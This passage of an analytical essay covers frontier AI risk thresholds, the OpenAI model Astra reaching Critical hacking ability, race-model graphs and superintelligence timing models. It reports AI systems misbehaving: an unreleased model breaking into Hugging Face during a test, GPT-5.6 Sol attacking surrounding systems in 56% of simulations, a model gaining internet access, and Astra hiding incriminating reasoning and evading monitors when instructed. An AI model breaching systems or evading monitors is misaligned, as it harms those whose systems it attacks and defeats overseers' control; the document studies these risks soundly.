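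In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this higher threshold. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. A safety margin works if models approach a threshold in small steps, because each step gives some warning. If one model goes from well below the threshold to well above it, the company finds out only once it has the model. Tests before release could still protect the public, but staff might already be using the model by then. Tests that earlier models already pass would not register the jump.

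### When has AI doubled the pace of research?

Anthropic has had even more trouble defining its threshold for automated research. Version 3.0 of its framework replaced two earlier thresholds with one, which the company revised in April and July 2026. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it sees or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, automation is a plausible cause, and further acceleration is likely.

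To "double" the rate of progress means to make two years of progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, together they give a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate gives an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year, not an 18-fold gain.

The July revision covered a harder case, in which progress would have fallen to half its usual pace because new ideas had become harder to find, but AI tools brought it back to normal. AI would then be responsible for half of all progress. Anthropic would still not count the threshold as met, because the slowdown might continue to cancel out the acceleration. The rule is defensible for detecting runaway progress, but applying it requires estimating how fast research would have gone without AI.

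In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These two judgments are compatible because an early warning threshold should be crossed before the danger arrives.

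In a financial filing on 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. In its system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic had written that the model did not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the filing relied on Anthropic's expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Whether Anthropic has met the threshold therefore depends partly on a forecast about the company, so no test of a single model can settle it.

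On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Version 3.4 allows a pause at this threshold but doesn't automatically require one. Anthropic had removed the language implying that it would pause nine months before it did so.

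### Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI's framework still required it to halt development at the Critical level when the company first had to apply that rule. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal.

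OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

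OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first Critical model. The framework does not specify how many critical systems count as "many", and one browser and one operating system do not obviously qualify, so the company had to use judgment and chose the more cautious answer.

The designation and the earlier suspicion led OpenAI to restrict development, but not to stop it entirely. The company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also suspended some reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results, for two weeks, partly because of a separate security breach. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work.

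On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Two days later it released the model, initially limiting the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The whole process took less than four weeks. Whether this followed the rule to halt depends on when OpenAI had "specified" adequate safeguards, and the framework lets the company decide that. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, had pointed out this kind of weakness. It called the new version clearly better than the old one but not much of a commitment, because the framework didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

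The separate breach illustrates why a level doesn't measure risk. During a test, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had not designated that model Critical. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company also wasn't monitoring the model, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

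OpenAI later simulated similar conditions, with production safeguards off, to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, rated High, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In a separate test of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%, before any outside filters. Astra looks safer on both measures, even though it is the more capable model.

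However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra reveals less incriminating information in its written reasoning than Sol does, and can sometimes evade monitors when testers tell it to. A successful harmful request to Astra could also do more damage than one to Sol. Readers can't infer any of this from the label "Critical".

OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update. The company announced a rewrite on 18 August, a month after dissolving the team responsible for the framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says the company was still working on a framework for its new practices. The post recommends that developers document the safety of each major reinforcement learning run before continuing it, and eventually write full safety cases, which are structured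 arguments based on evidence.

By then OpenAI had paused training again, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, organises safeguards by stage, from research through staff use to public release, and requires a review before a model moves to the next stage.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved from fixed lists of safeguards towards written arguments about risk. Such an argument can cover who has access to a model and whether its filters work, but it is harder to check than a claim that a model has reached the High tier, especially when the company that wrote it has removed some of the evidence.

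## Phase diagrams and other illustrative graphs

A capability level describes a model but not the safeguards around it. A graph can show both, with capability on one axis, protection on the other, and a line separating safe combinations from dangerous ones. Such graphs look like phase diagrams, which physicists use to show what state a substance is in under given conditions.

The phase diagram of water has temperature on one axis and pressure on the other, and lines divide it into ice, liquid and vapour. At sea level, water crosses the line from liquid to vapour at 100 degrees Celsius. At the top of Everest, where the air pressure is about a third as high, it boils at about 70. Experimenters found these lines by heating and squeezing water, and theory supports them. The slope of the boiling line follows from how much heat it takes to vaporise water and how much the water expands. Anyone with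 a thermometer and a pressure gauge can locate their own water on the diagram.

Nobody can measure the quantities on the axes of most AI graphs. Some authors compute their lines from a stated model, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom does in his contour plots of how long to delay superintelligence. Others draw the lines by hand to express a view. Readers can tell which kind of graph they are looking at by changing one assumption and seeing whether they can recalculate the lines themselves or would have to ask the author. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) uses the word "fake" in its title to warn readers not to mistake its graphs for data.

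### A race between two teams

In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues modelled a race to build AI that would dominate some field. Their *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020) presents a simpler version. In each round, two teams each choose whether to follow safety precautions. Following them costs money and gives a team a speed of 1, while skipping them gives it a higher speed, s. Both teams earn a little from products during the race. The first to finish takes a large prize, and teams that finish together share it. A team that always skips precautions has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

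If the prize is large enough, the other income hardly matters. The table shows a team's average earnings per round in that case, where 1 is the whole prize divided by the number of rounds a safe team needs.

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team always safe | ½ | 0 |
| Team always unsafe | (1 − p)s | (1 − p)s/2 |

The s appears in the bottom row because unsafe teams finish in fewer rounds, so they earn the prize faster.

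Two lines follow from this table. Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if ½ is more than (1 − p)s/2, which means

p > 1 − 1/s

The other line shows which habit spreads. The model assumes that teams in a large population copy those that do better, so the habit that earns more against an even mix of rivals is likelier to take over. Safety wins if ½ + 0 is more than (1 − p)s + (1 − p)s/2, which means

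p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the lines are at 33% and 78%.

| Probability of disaster | Better for the teams as a group | Habit that spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

When the chance of disaster is 60%, two safe teams earn 0.5 each and two unsafe teams earn 0.3 each, so both would prefer that everyone followed the precautions. But if only one team skips them, it earns 0.6 and its rival earns nothing. Each team therefore gains by skipping the precautions, whatever the other does. Han and colleagues argue that only this middle region needs regulation.

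The positions of the lines depend on the assumptions that the prize is much larger than other income, that the faster team takes all of it, and that a disaster hurts only the team that caused it. The last assumption matters most for policy, because "better for the group" then ignores everyone outside the race. Suppose each disaster also did nine times as much harm to outsiders as to the team. Skipping precautions would then be better overall only if the probability of disaster were below 3.3%, instead of 33%. The other line wouldn't move, since the teams' own incentives would be the same. The region that needs regulation would therefore run from 3.3% to 78%.

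Models with many more inputs can be just as sensitive. EleutherAI's 2026 model predicts whether people can keep control of AI that helps build its successors. It predicts success or failure depending on which input values are chosen from the ranges its authors find plausible.

### Testing the race on people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a similar game online in pairs. Each person ran a company and chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Unsafe development was 1.5 times as fast and paid more per round. The company that had progressed furthest by the end won 100 units of the game's currency. A winner who had always chosen unsafe development then had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything,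 depending on the group. A winner who had chosen it half the time had half that chance.

Each of these three probabilities falls in a different region of the table. In the game, however, speed doesn't shorten the race, so the lines between regions are in different places. With the game's payoffs and an average length of nine rounds, they are at about 13% and 66%. The three groups are still in three different regions, but a 20% chance of disaster moves from the first region to the second. Someone who copied the published graph without checking whether speed shortens the race would draw the wrong conclusion about a 20% risk.

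The model predicts that the safe habit should win at 90% and lose at 60%. In the experiment, people chose unsafe development at almost exactly the same rate in both groups. Their rival's last choice mattered more. People were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, which makes them weaker evidence than the lack of a difference between the groups.

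The line at 66% is much less sharp than the line between water and steam. Water turns to steam abruptly at 100 degrees, but in the race model the line marks where people earn the same from either habit, so the incentive to switch is weakest close to it. In the version of the model that best fit Fernández Domingos and Han's results, people copy success only weakly and often act at random, so behaviour changes gradually across the graph.

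### The safety tax

One researcher published hand-drawn "safety tax" graphs in two forum posts. The graphs show how much safety effort a dangerous technology requires as it grows more powerful.

The diagram starts with capability on the horizontal axis and the safety needed to avert disaster on the vertical axis. For some problems, the curve flattens. For example, once builders know how to make fire-resistant materials, they can use them in much larger buildings at little extra cost. For others, such as computer security, the curve keeps rising because each new system gives attackers new ways to break in.

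Neither axis has a unit yet, so the author measures both by the total resources that people have put in, such as dollars or months of researchers' time. The safety tax is the ratio of the two. These invented figures show how it could peak:

| Total spent on capability | Total needed for safety | Safety tax |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $50 million | 5% |
| $10 billion | $2 billion | 20% |
| $100 billion | $5 billion | 5% |

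Safety work can still be necessary when the tax is falling. Between the last two rows, the developer has to spend another $3 billion on safety, but it spends another $90 billion on capability.

On ordinary axes, the first two rows would both fall in the left tenth of the graph, so the author switches to logarithmic axes. A constant tax is then a 45-degree line, and a higher tax is a parallel line further up. Next, the author puts the tax on the vertical axis, which makes those lines flat and any peak easy to see.

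The last step replaces the single curve with contours, like the height lines on a map. Each contour shows the tax needed to keep the risk at a given level. If the world is willing to accept a 10% tax, a reader can follow the 10% line across to find the risk at each level of capability. Widely spaced contours indicate great uncertainty about how hard the safety problem is.

This graph illustrates the claim that the tax for AI will probably peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat better than people at most intellectual work. AI that is only about as clever as people would have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe, partly because a developer could watch for them. By the time AI is vastly superior to people, researchers will probably have found designs that need little supervision. In between, AI may speed up capability research much more than safety research,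 because capability progress is easier to score.

These arguments are reasonable, but they are the only support for the curve. The author admits to not being very confident and writes that "it seems better to be wrong than vague". Being specific helped to some extent, because the graph drew a more specific objection than a general statement that AI will be risky for a while would have. One reader questioned the fall on the right of the graph, giving only a 30–40% chance that superintelligent AI would by default reason well enough about philosophical questions to avoid causing a catastrophe.

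However, the claim is still vague. The graph doesn't show the height of the peak or how much spending corresponds to "moderately superintelligent", so a reader couldn't use it to decide how much to budget for the peak or when. The author also warns that capability and safety "aren't really scalars", meaning that a single number can't describe either. Two developers could spend the same amount on safety and get very different protection. For example, Anthropic had already paid for its bioweapon filters when a wrong setting switched them off for its contractors.

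A smooth curve also suggests that developers will have warning before the peak. If a single model takes a company from the first row of the table to the second, the tax it needs to pay quadruples, and the company has to find almost $2 billion for safety before it can use that model. The author mentions this possibility, but the curve makes it easy to forget.

### How much of the picture is red

Readers tend to take the size of a region for its probability, but the size depends on the range of the axes. Suppose AI is dangerous whenever monitoring is less than three times as strong as the AI's ability to evade it. On a graph with monitoring from 0 to 10 and evasion from 0 to 1, the dangerous region covers 15% of the area. Extending the evasion axis to 10 raises that to about 83%, although the rule is the same.

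| Range of monitoring | Range of evasion | Share of the plot that is red |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0 to 1 | 15% |
| 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 83% |

The first graph makes danger look like an unlucky exception, confined to one corner, and the second makes safety look that way, even though the two authors agree about everything. For example, if monitoring is 6 and evasion is 1, both graphs show that the AI is safe. Logarithmic axes running from 0.1 to 10 would change the picture again, making 71% of the plot red.

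The race model has the same problem. Han and colleagues write that the conflict between private and social interest occupies "a large parameter space". That region covers 46% of the graph if the axis for unsafe teams' speed runs from 1 to 2, 27% if it runs to 5, and 17% if it runs to 10. To turn an area into a probability, someone has to specify how likely each point is, which the axes don't show.

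Counting dots can mislead in a similar way. Globaia's *How It Could Go* maps 26 possible futures by how much control people keep and how well they live. It presents the pattern as a finding: "The clustering reveals something: most scenarios involve surrendering control." But the pattern depends on which futures the mapmakers included and how finely they divided them. Suppose 16 of the 26, or 62%, involved surrendering control. The page also lets readers add eight routes to an AI takeover, and its recap counts all 34 as futures. Adding them would raise the share to 24 of 34, or 71%, without any new evidence about AI.

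The map is useful as a checklist, since a reader may find a future they had not considered. Globaia is more careful elsewhere on the page, where a chart of P(doom) estimates uses different marker shapes for people who answered different questions.

### Ten levels of difficulty

Some graphs have only one axis. Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a well-known one for the difficulty of alignment (getting AI to act as people intend). It runs from trivial to impossible, with building the steam engine, the Apollo moon programme and P versus NP, a famously hard problem in mathematics, in between. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* turns this into a numbered scale. Each level is defined by the method that would suffice to align AI powerful enough to transform the world.

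| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training without obviously bad goals |
| 2 | Training on people's feedback |
| 3 | Adding feedback from AI |
| 4 | Using AI to help people supervise work they can't judge alone |
| 5 | Having AI research better supervision |
| 6 | Inspecting the AI's internal workings during supervision |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained AI |
| 8 | A theory that predicts misbehaviour in advance |
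| 9 | Replacing deep learning, the basis of today's AI |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

These levels are clearer than "easy" or "hard" because two people who disagree can name the method they disagree about. For example, someone at level 3 thinks that AI which behaves well under testing is probably safe, while someone at level 6 thinks it may be pretending.

The post describes the scale as ordinal, with suspected big jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8, so averaging levels can be badly misleading. For example, a researcher who thinks levels 2 and 8 are equally likely would get an average of 5, which suggests using AI to research better supervision. That work would be unnecessary at level 2 and would fail at level 8. The post warns that strategies that are good in an easy world can be catastrophic in a hard one, so the researcher needs to consider both possibilities.

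Even the order of the levels is uncertain. The post defines difficulty as the complexity and effort required, but the author ranks methods by which problems they solve, and admits that inspecting an AI's internal workings (level 6) could be easier than getting AI-assisted supervision to work (level 4). A higher level means people need a more powerful method, which may or may not take more work to develop.

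People can also choose different levels without disagreeing about the technology. One person may want a method that works however intelligent AI becomes, while another may want only to align an AI good enough to take over alignment research. If AI-assisted supervision works up to that point and fails beyond it, the second person would choose level 4 and the first a higher level. A follow-up a year later, *How difficult is AI alignment*, reported still no consensus on the difficulty.

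Olah's comparisons give a better sense of scale but don't specify a unit of difficulty. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* guesses that the work is about 10–20% done. That percentage only makes sense if difficulty is an amount of work, such as the number of years researchers would need. A steam engine and the Apollo programme can be compared this way, but it's harder to say how much work an unsolved mathematical problem needs.

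Low difficulty doesn't imply low risk either. Hubinger writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that if alignment only requires training away problems people can easily detect, he expects developers to succeed. But *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that humanity would probably still die unless governments and developers took the danger more seriously. The same mark on Olah's graph could therefore go with very different P(doom)s, because the graph leaves out how hard people will try.

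### A gap without a scale

An equation can give the same impression of measurement as a graph. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define the "capability-control gap" as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where the first term is what AI can do at time t, and the second is how well developers, governments and technical safeguards can monitor and restrain it. Subtraction requires both terms to be in the same unit. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that they have no such unit, and call the equation "conceptual notation". They add that rescaling two unrelated indices to run from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable.

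For example, suppose an AI improves from solving 60% of a set of hacking tasks to solving 80%, while its filters improve from blocking 90% of harmful requests to blocking 99%. One analyst uses these percentages as they are. Another scores the filters by the number of tenfold cuts in the share of harmful requests that get through, with four cuts counting as a perfect 1. Blocking 90% is one cut, which scores 0.25, and blocking 99% is two, which scores 0.5.

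| Control index | Gap before | Gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests blocked | 0.60 − 0.90 = −0.30 | 0.80 − 0.99 = −0.19 | Widens |
| Number of tenfold cuts | 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | Narrows |

Both indices run from 0 to 1 and describe the same filters. An analyst could choose one to show that control was slipping, or the other to show that it was catching up.

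Sienicki and Sienicki then derive that the gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. They note that this follows from the definition and isn't evidence that the gap is widening. A widening gap might still leave enough protection, and a constant gap might already be dangerous. They recommend checking the safeguards against each type of failure separately, because a single total could hide a serious weakness behind improvements elsewhere. This is good advice, but it makes the equation largely unnecessary. We could just ask "Can our safeguards still handle what this model can do?", which doesn't imply that anyone has calculated the difference between capability and control.

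### What moves the lines

A model can still be useful when nobody knows where the present lies on its graph. In the race model, both lines move down if unsafe teams have less of a speed advantage. If skipping precautions makes a team only 1.1 times as fast, the lines fall from 33% and 78% to 9% and 70%. So even without knowing the exact chance of disaster, we can see that slowing down teams that cut corners makes safety more likely to spread.

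The lines also show that, in this model, sharing the prize does more good than narrowing the gap in speed. Even when the speed advantage is tiny, unsafe habits spread at any probability of disaster up to about 67%, because the slightly faster team still takes the whole prize. If two teams instead split the prize in proportion to their speed, and a safe team keeps its share when its rival has a disaster, the second line coincides with the first at every speed. The conflict between private and group interest then disappears. For example, with a speed of 1.5 and a 60% chance of disaster, a safe team earns 0.6 against an unsafe rival, and the unsafe rival earns 0.36.

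Other recommendations depend on where the present lies on the diagram. Han and colleagues let safe teams punish unsafe ones by slowing them down, which slows the safe teams equally. If the punishment is severe enough to stop both teams, safety spreads throughout the middle region. But when the chance of disaster is below the 33% line, Han and colleagues count punishment as over-regulation that holds back useful innovation. Rewards that help safe teams move faster don't have this drawback. A government that feared over-regulation would want to know whether the chance of disaster was above or below the line. It would also want to know whether the line should be at 33% or, if harm to outsiders is counted, closer to 3%.

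The drawn graphs support weaker conclusions of the same kind. Anything that speeds up safety research more than capability research should lower the safety tax, wherever the tax peaks. But deciding which years to prepare for requires knowing where the peak is, and that rests on the author's judgment.

Experiments can also show that a graph has the wrong axes. The race model's graph plots speed and the probability of disaster, but the people in Fernández Domingos and Han's game seemed to respond more to their rival's last move and to being behind. If developers behave the same way, letting them verify that their rivals are taking precautions could improve safety more than raising the penalty for a disaster. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing the effects of monitoring and binding commitments in later versions of the game.

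## When a risk number changes a decision

A government deciding whether to pay for a precaution usually needs to know only whether catastrophe is likely enough to justify the cost, not the exact probability.

### The break-even probability

Suppose an AI catastrophe has probability p and would cost L. A precaution costs C and cuts the expected loss by a fraction r. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, the government pays C and still faces an expected loss of (1 − r)pL. The precaution is worth its cost if C is less than rpL, which means

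p > C / (rL)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and a $1 billion precaution would cut the expected loss by a tenth, the break-even probability is $1 billion / (0.1 × $1 trillion), or 1%.

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss avoided | Gain after paying $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.1 billion | −$0.9 billion |
| 1% | $1 billion | 0 |
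| 5% | $5 billion | $4 billion |
| 50% | $50 billion | $49 billion |

Two ministers who put the risk at 5% and 50% should both buy this precaution. If they put it at 0.1% and 5% instead, only the second should buy it. The same two estimates can matter for one decision but not another. A precaution that costs $100 billion and halves the risk has a break-even probability of 20%, so the ministers at 5% and 50% should vote differently on it.

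The other inputs deserve as much argument as p. If the $1 billion precaution cuts the risk by only 1%, the break-even probability rises from 1% to 10%. If the catastrophe is human extinction, L is far more than $1 trillion. Counting each of 8 billion deaths as a loss of $10 million lowers the break-even probability to about one in 8 million, assuming the precaution cuts the risk by a tenth. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, whose median was 0.12%, would then have reason to pay, as would the people who said 20%. The sceptics could still object that nobody knows whether $1 billion would cut the risk of extinction that much, or that the precaution might increase the risk.

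People can also agree on every probability and still have different break-even points. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each choose between racing to build superintelligence and pausing. The risk at which pausing becomes a country's best choice depends on the capability gap between it and its rival.

### When to pay for a better estimate

The same example shows how much a government should pay to learn more. Suppose it thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%. The average, 2.55%, is above 1%, so it should buy the precaution, for an expected gain of $1.55 billion.

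Suppose a study could reveal the true risk before the government decides. If the risk is 5%, the government buys the precaution and gains $4 billion. If it is 0.1%, the government doesn't buy it and gains nothing. The average gain is $2 billion, which is $450 million more than without the study, so the study is worth up to $450 million. Decision theorists call this the value of information. If the two possible risks were 5% and 50%, the study would be worth nothing for this decision, because the government would buy the precaution either way.

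Errors can quickly reduce a study's value. Suppose the study is right 80% of the time. If it reports a low risk, there is still a 20% chance that the risk is 5%, and the average risk is 1.08%. That is just above the threshold for buying the precaution, so the government should buy it whatever the study reports, and the study is worth nothing. A study that is right 90% of the time would lower the average to 0.59% after reporting a low risk, which is enough to change the decision and would make the study worth about $205 million.

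This is a useful check on proposals for more research into AI risk. Someone who wants a government to wait for better evidence should be able to name a result that would change the government's decision. The calculation also assumes that waiting does no harm. If the catastrophe might happen during the study, the government has to subtract that risk from the study's value.

### Asking for a policy instead

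Yudkowsky thinks people should stop exchanging P(doom) estimates. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he first argues that a useful probability has to be conditional on what people do. He adds that people with the same number can have very different models of the world, that most have no training in calibration, and that forcing a rough intuition into a number may distort it. He also thinks people mostly use the number as a badge of identity, like an astrological sign. He would rather ask them for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" for preventing extinction.

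The first two complaints fit the break-even formula. Clara, the hypothetical forecaster from earlier, gave a 30% chance that AI would take over if someone built it, a weighted average of 40% under present policies and 10% under strict regulation. Felix might also say 30%, but think that regulation would make no difference. Clara has a strong reason to support regulation, since she expects it to remove three quarters of the risk, and Felix has none. Their shared P(doom) doesn't show how much regulation would reduce the risk, which is what a regulator needs to know.

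Yudkowsky's question would immediately expose this difference, but it is also ambiguous. The commenter 1a3orn asked whose policy Yudkowsky meant, since a treaty, an American regulation and a rule inside AI companies are very different. The best answer might also be several measures that are each insufficient alone. Another reader asked how safe is safe enough, because policies that leave a 10% or a 1% chance of extinction could both count as "preventing" it. A third compared the question to asking someone in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next 50 years.

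The word "minimum" also doesn't suit a choice between imperfect options. A policy that cuts the risk from 40% to 20% doesn't prevent extinction in Yudkowsky's sense, but it may be well worth adopting. One commenter who works on preventing AI takeover reported constantly thinking about the probability of a bad outcome given a particular strategy and particular facts, such as whether a leading company is responsible and has a three-year lead. Planners need such conditional probabilities, which address Yudkowsky's first complaint without giving up numbers.

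Risk numbers are easy to misuse. The post recommends separating the risk from building superintelligence soon with present techniques from the overall risk. A reader replied that developers will probably be using different techniques by the time they build it, and that people would soon quote the first, higher figure as a forecast. It seems better to ask for a policy first, and then for the risk with and without it, than to ask for either figure alone.

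### How long to wait for superintelligence

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is probably the most ambitious attempt to turn such numbers into a decision. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Waiting gives the surgeons time to improve, but patients die in the meantime.

The basic model counts only the life expectancy of people alive today and needs four inputs:

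- Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average, which corresponds to a 2.5% chance of dying each year.
- After a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they live another 1,400 years on average.
- A launch today has some probability of killing everyone.
- Safety research cuts that probability by a fixed percentage each year.

If the only choice is to launch now or never, a launch with risk x gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years of remaining life. That is more than the 40 years they would have without a launch as long as x is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the break-even risk would fall to 33%.

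When waiting is possible, the best launch date comes from comparing two rates. Suppose safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year. At a risk of 50%, someone alive today has a 50% chance of reaching the long life if the launch happens now. After a year's wait they have a 97.5% chance of still being alive and a 55% chance of a successful launch, or 53.6% altogether, so waiting is better. At a risk of 10%, launching now gives 90% and waiting a year gives 88.8%, so launching is better. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

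(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (0.025), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and s the speed of safety progress (0.105 for a 10% yearly cut). This gives 18.6%. One row of Bostrom's table follows directly:

| Risk if launched today | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% or 5% | None |
| 20% | 8.1 months |
| 50% | 9.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years |
| 99% | 15.9 years |

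Each wait in this row lasts until the risk reaches 18.6%. The "8.1 months" looks far more exact than it should, because launching somewhat earlier or later is almost as good. Waiting 8.1 months gives people about 1,121 expected years, and launching at once gives 1,120. Waiting three years gives 1,112 but cuts the risk at launch from 18.6% to 14.6%.

Bostrom also draws contours that join all the combinations of initial risk and safety progress with the same best delay. His formula puts these points on the five-year contour:

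| Yearly cut in risk | Initial risk at which a five-year wait is best |
|---|---|
| 2% | 59% |
| 5% | 41% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 40% | 58% |

The contour dips in the middle because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. Long delays are best when the initial risk is high and progress is moderate.

The most startling result is that if safety research is making no progress, people should launch at once even with a 95% chance of killing everyone. This follows because 5% of 1,400 years is 70 years, which is more than 40. But if people value each future year 3% less than the one before, they gain much less from living 1,400 years. The highest acceptable risk then falls from 97% to about 44%, and the advice at 95% changes from "launch now" to "never". A modest change in how much people care about the distant future matters more here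 than whether P(doom) is 50% or 90%.

Later versions of the model let safety progress speed up once a system exists that researchers can test. The best plan is then often to build it quickly and pause for a few months or years before using it widely. In another version, tests give some information about how dangerous the system is. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch by about two years and lowers the average risk from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, a good result makes further waiting unnecessary, so testing brings the launch forward by about two years and raises the average risk slightly. Testing improves the expected outcome by Bostrom's measure in both scenarios.

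In the basic model, the only danger during a pause is death from ordinary causes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adds the danger from AI the lab already has. Suppose later development carries a 10% risk and another month of research would cut that by a fiftieth, or 0.2 percentage points. Waiting is worthwhile only if the lab's existing AI has less than a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe during that month. This comparison assumes the lab later resumes the path it would have followed anyway, which may be wrong if it has more computing power by then.

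### Who counts, and who might live longer anyway

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves future generations out of its calculation, and critics think this largely determines the answer. A reader of the forum version tested the effect by assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live later. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. With the longer delay, people would still expect about 1,000 more years of life, and the risk at launch would be about 6%.

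Giving future people full weight changes the answer further. The main risk of waiting is then that something else destroys humanity, which is much less likely than an individual dying. If that chance were 0.1% a year and superintelligence would remove it, the best time to launch would be when AI risk had fallen to about 1% instead of 18.6%. Binder (2021), using an earlier timing model in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept risks of a few percent, which are still alarming but far below 95%.

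The same reader raised a problem that arises even if only living people count. The basic model gives the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to a plan that certainly kills 97% of people so that the rest can live 1,400 years. Most people would find the plan horrifying, even though, unlike the gamble, it guarantees survivors who could have children. Bostrom replied that his simplest model ignores how lives are distributed, and that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance. Both points are fair, but they are also reasons not to treat the break-even figure as a risk anyone should accept.

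Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the paper never mentions consent. He would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a gamble. He doubts ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000.

Another criticism is that ordinary medical research might slow ageing without superintelligence, whereas the model counts delay as harmful because people keep dying at today's rate. If such research halved the death rate, the risk at which to launch would fall from 18.6% to 10%, and the best delay for an initial risk of 50% would rise from 9.4 to 15.3 years. Bostrom calculates the effect of a sharp fall in mortality and agrees that it could delay the best launch date considerably. A commenter complained that he never estimates how likely such a fall is, although he models the pace of safety research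 in great detail. Bostrom replied that progress on longevity had been slow so far but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he counts as another reason to pause late instead of early.

Bostrom defends the models as illustrations of how different assumptions affect the answer. In the comments he advised readers not to focus too much on the exact numbers, and said he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, or the one he holds overall. He also warns in the paper that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström calls the paper's statement of scope a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions that readers may still act on. This criticism seems partly right, because Bostrom concludes without any condition that surgery is the appropriate analogy, and offers a practical slogan, "swift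 to harbor, slow to berth". But the models are useful for finding out what a person would have to believe to favour a quick launch, and the critics used them for this.

### Limits on acceptable risk

Some industries set a risk threshold, a stated limit on how likely a given harm may be. Unlike a break-even probability, this limit doesn't rise when the benefits do. A very profitable factory might pass a cost-benefit test even if it gave its neighbours a 1% chance of dying each year, but a limit below 1% would still rule it out.

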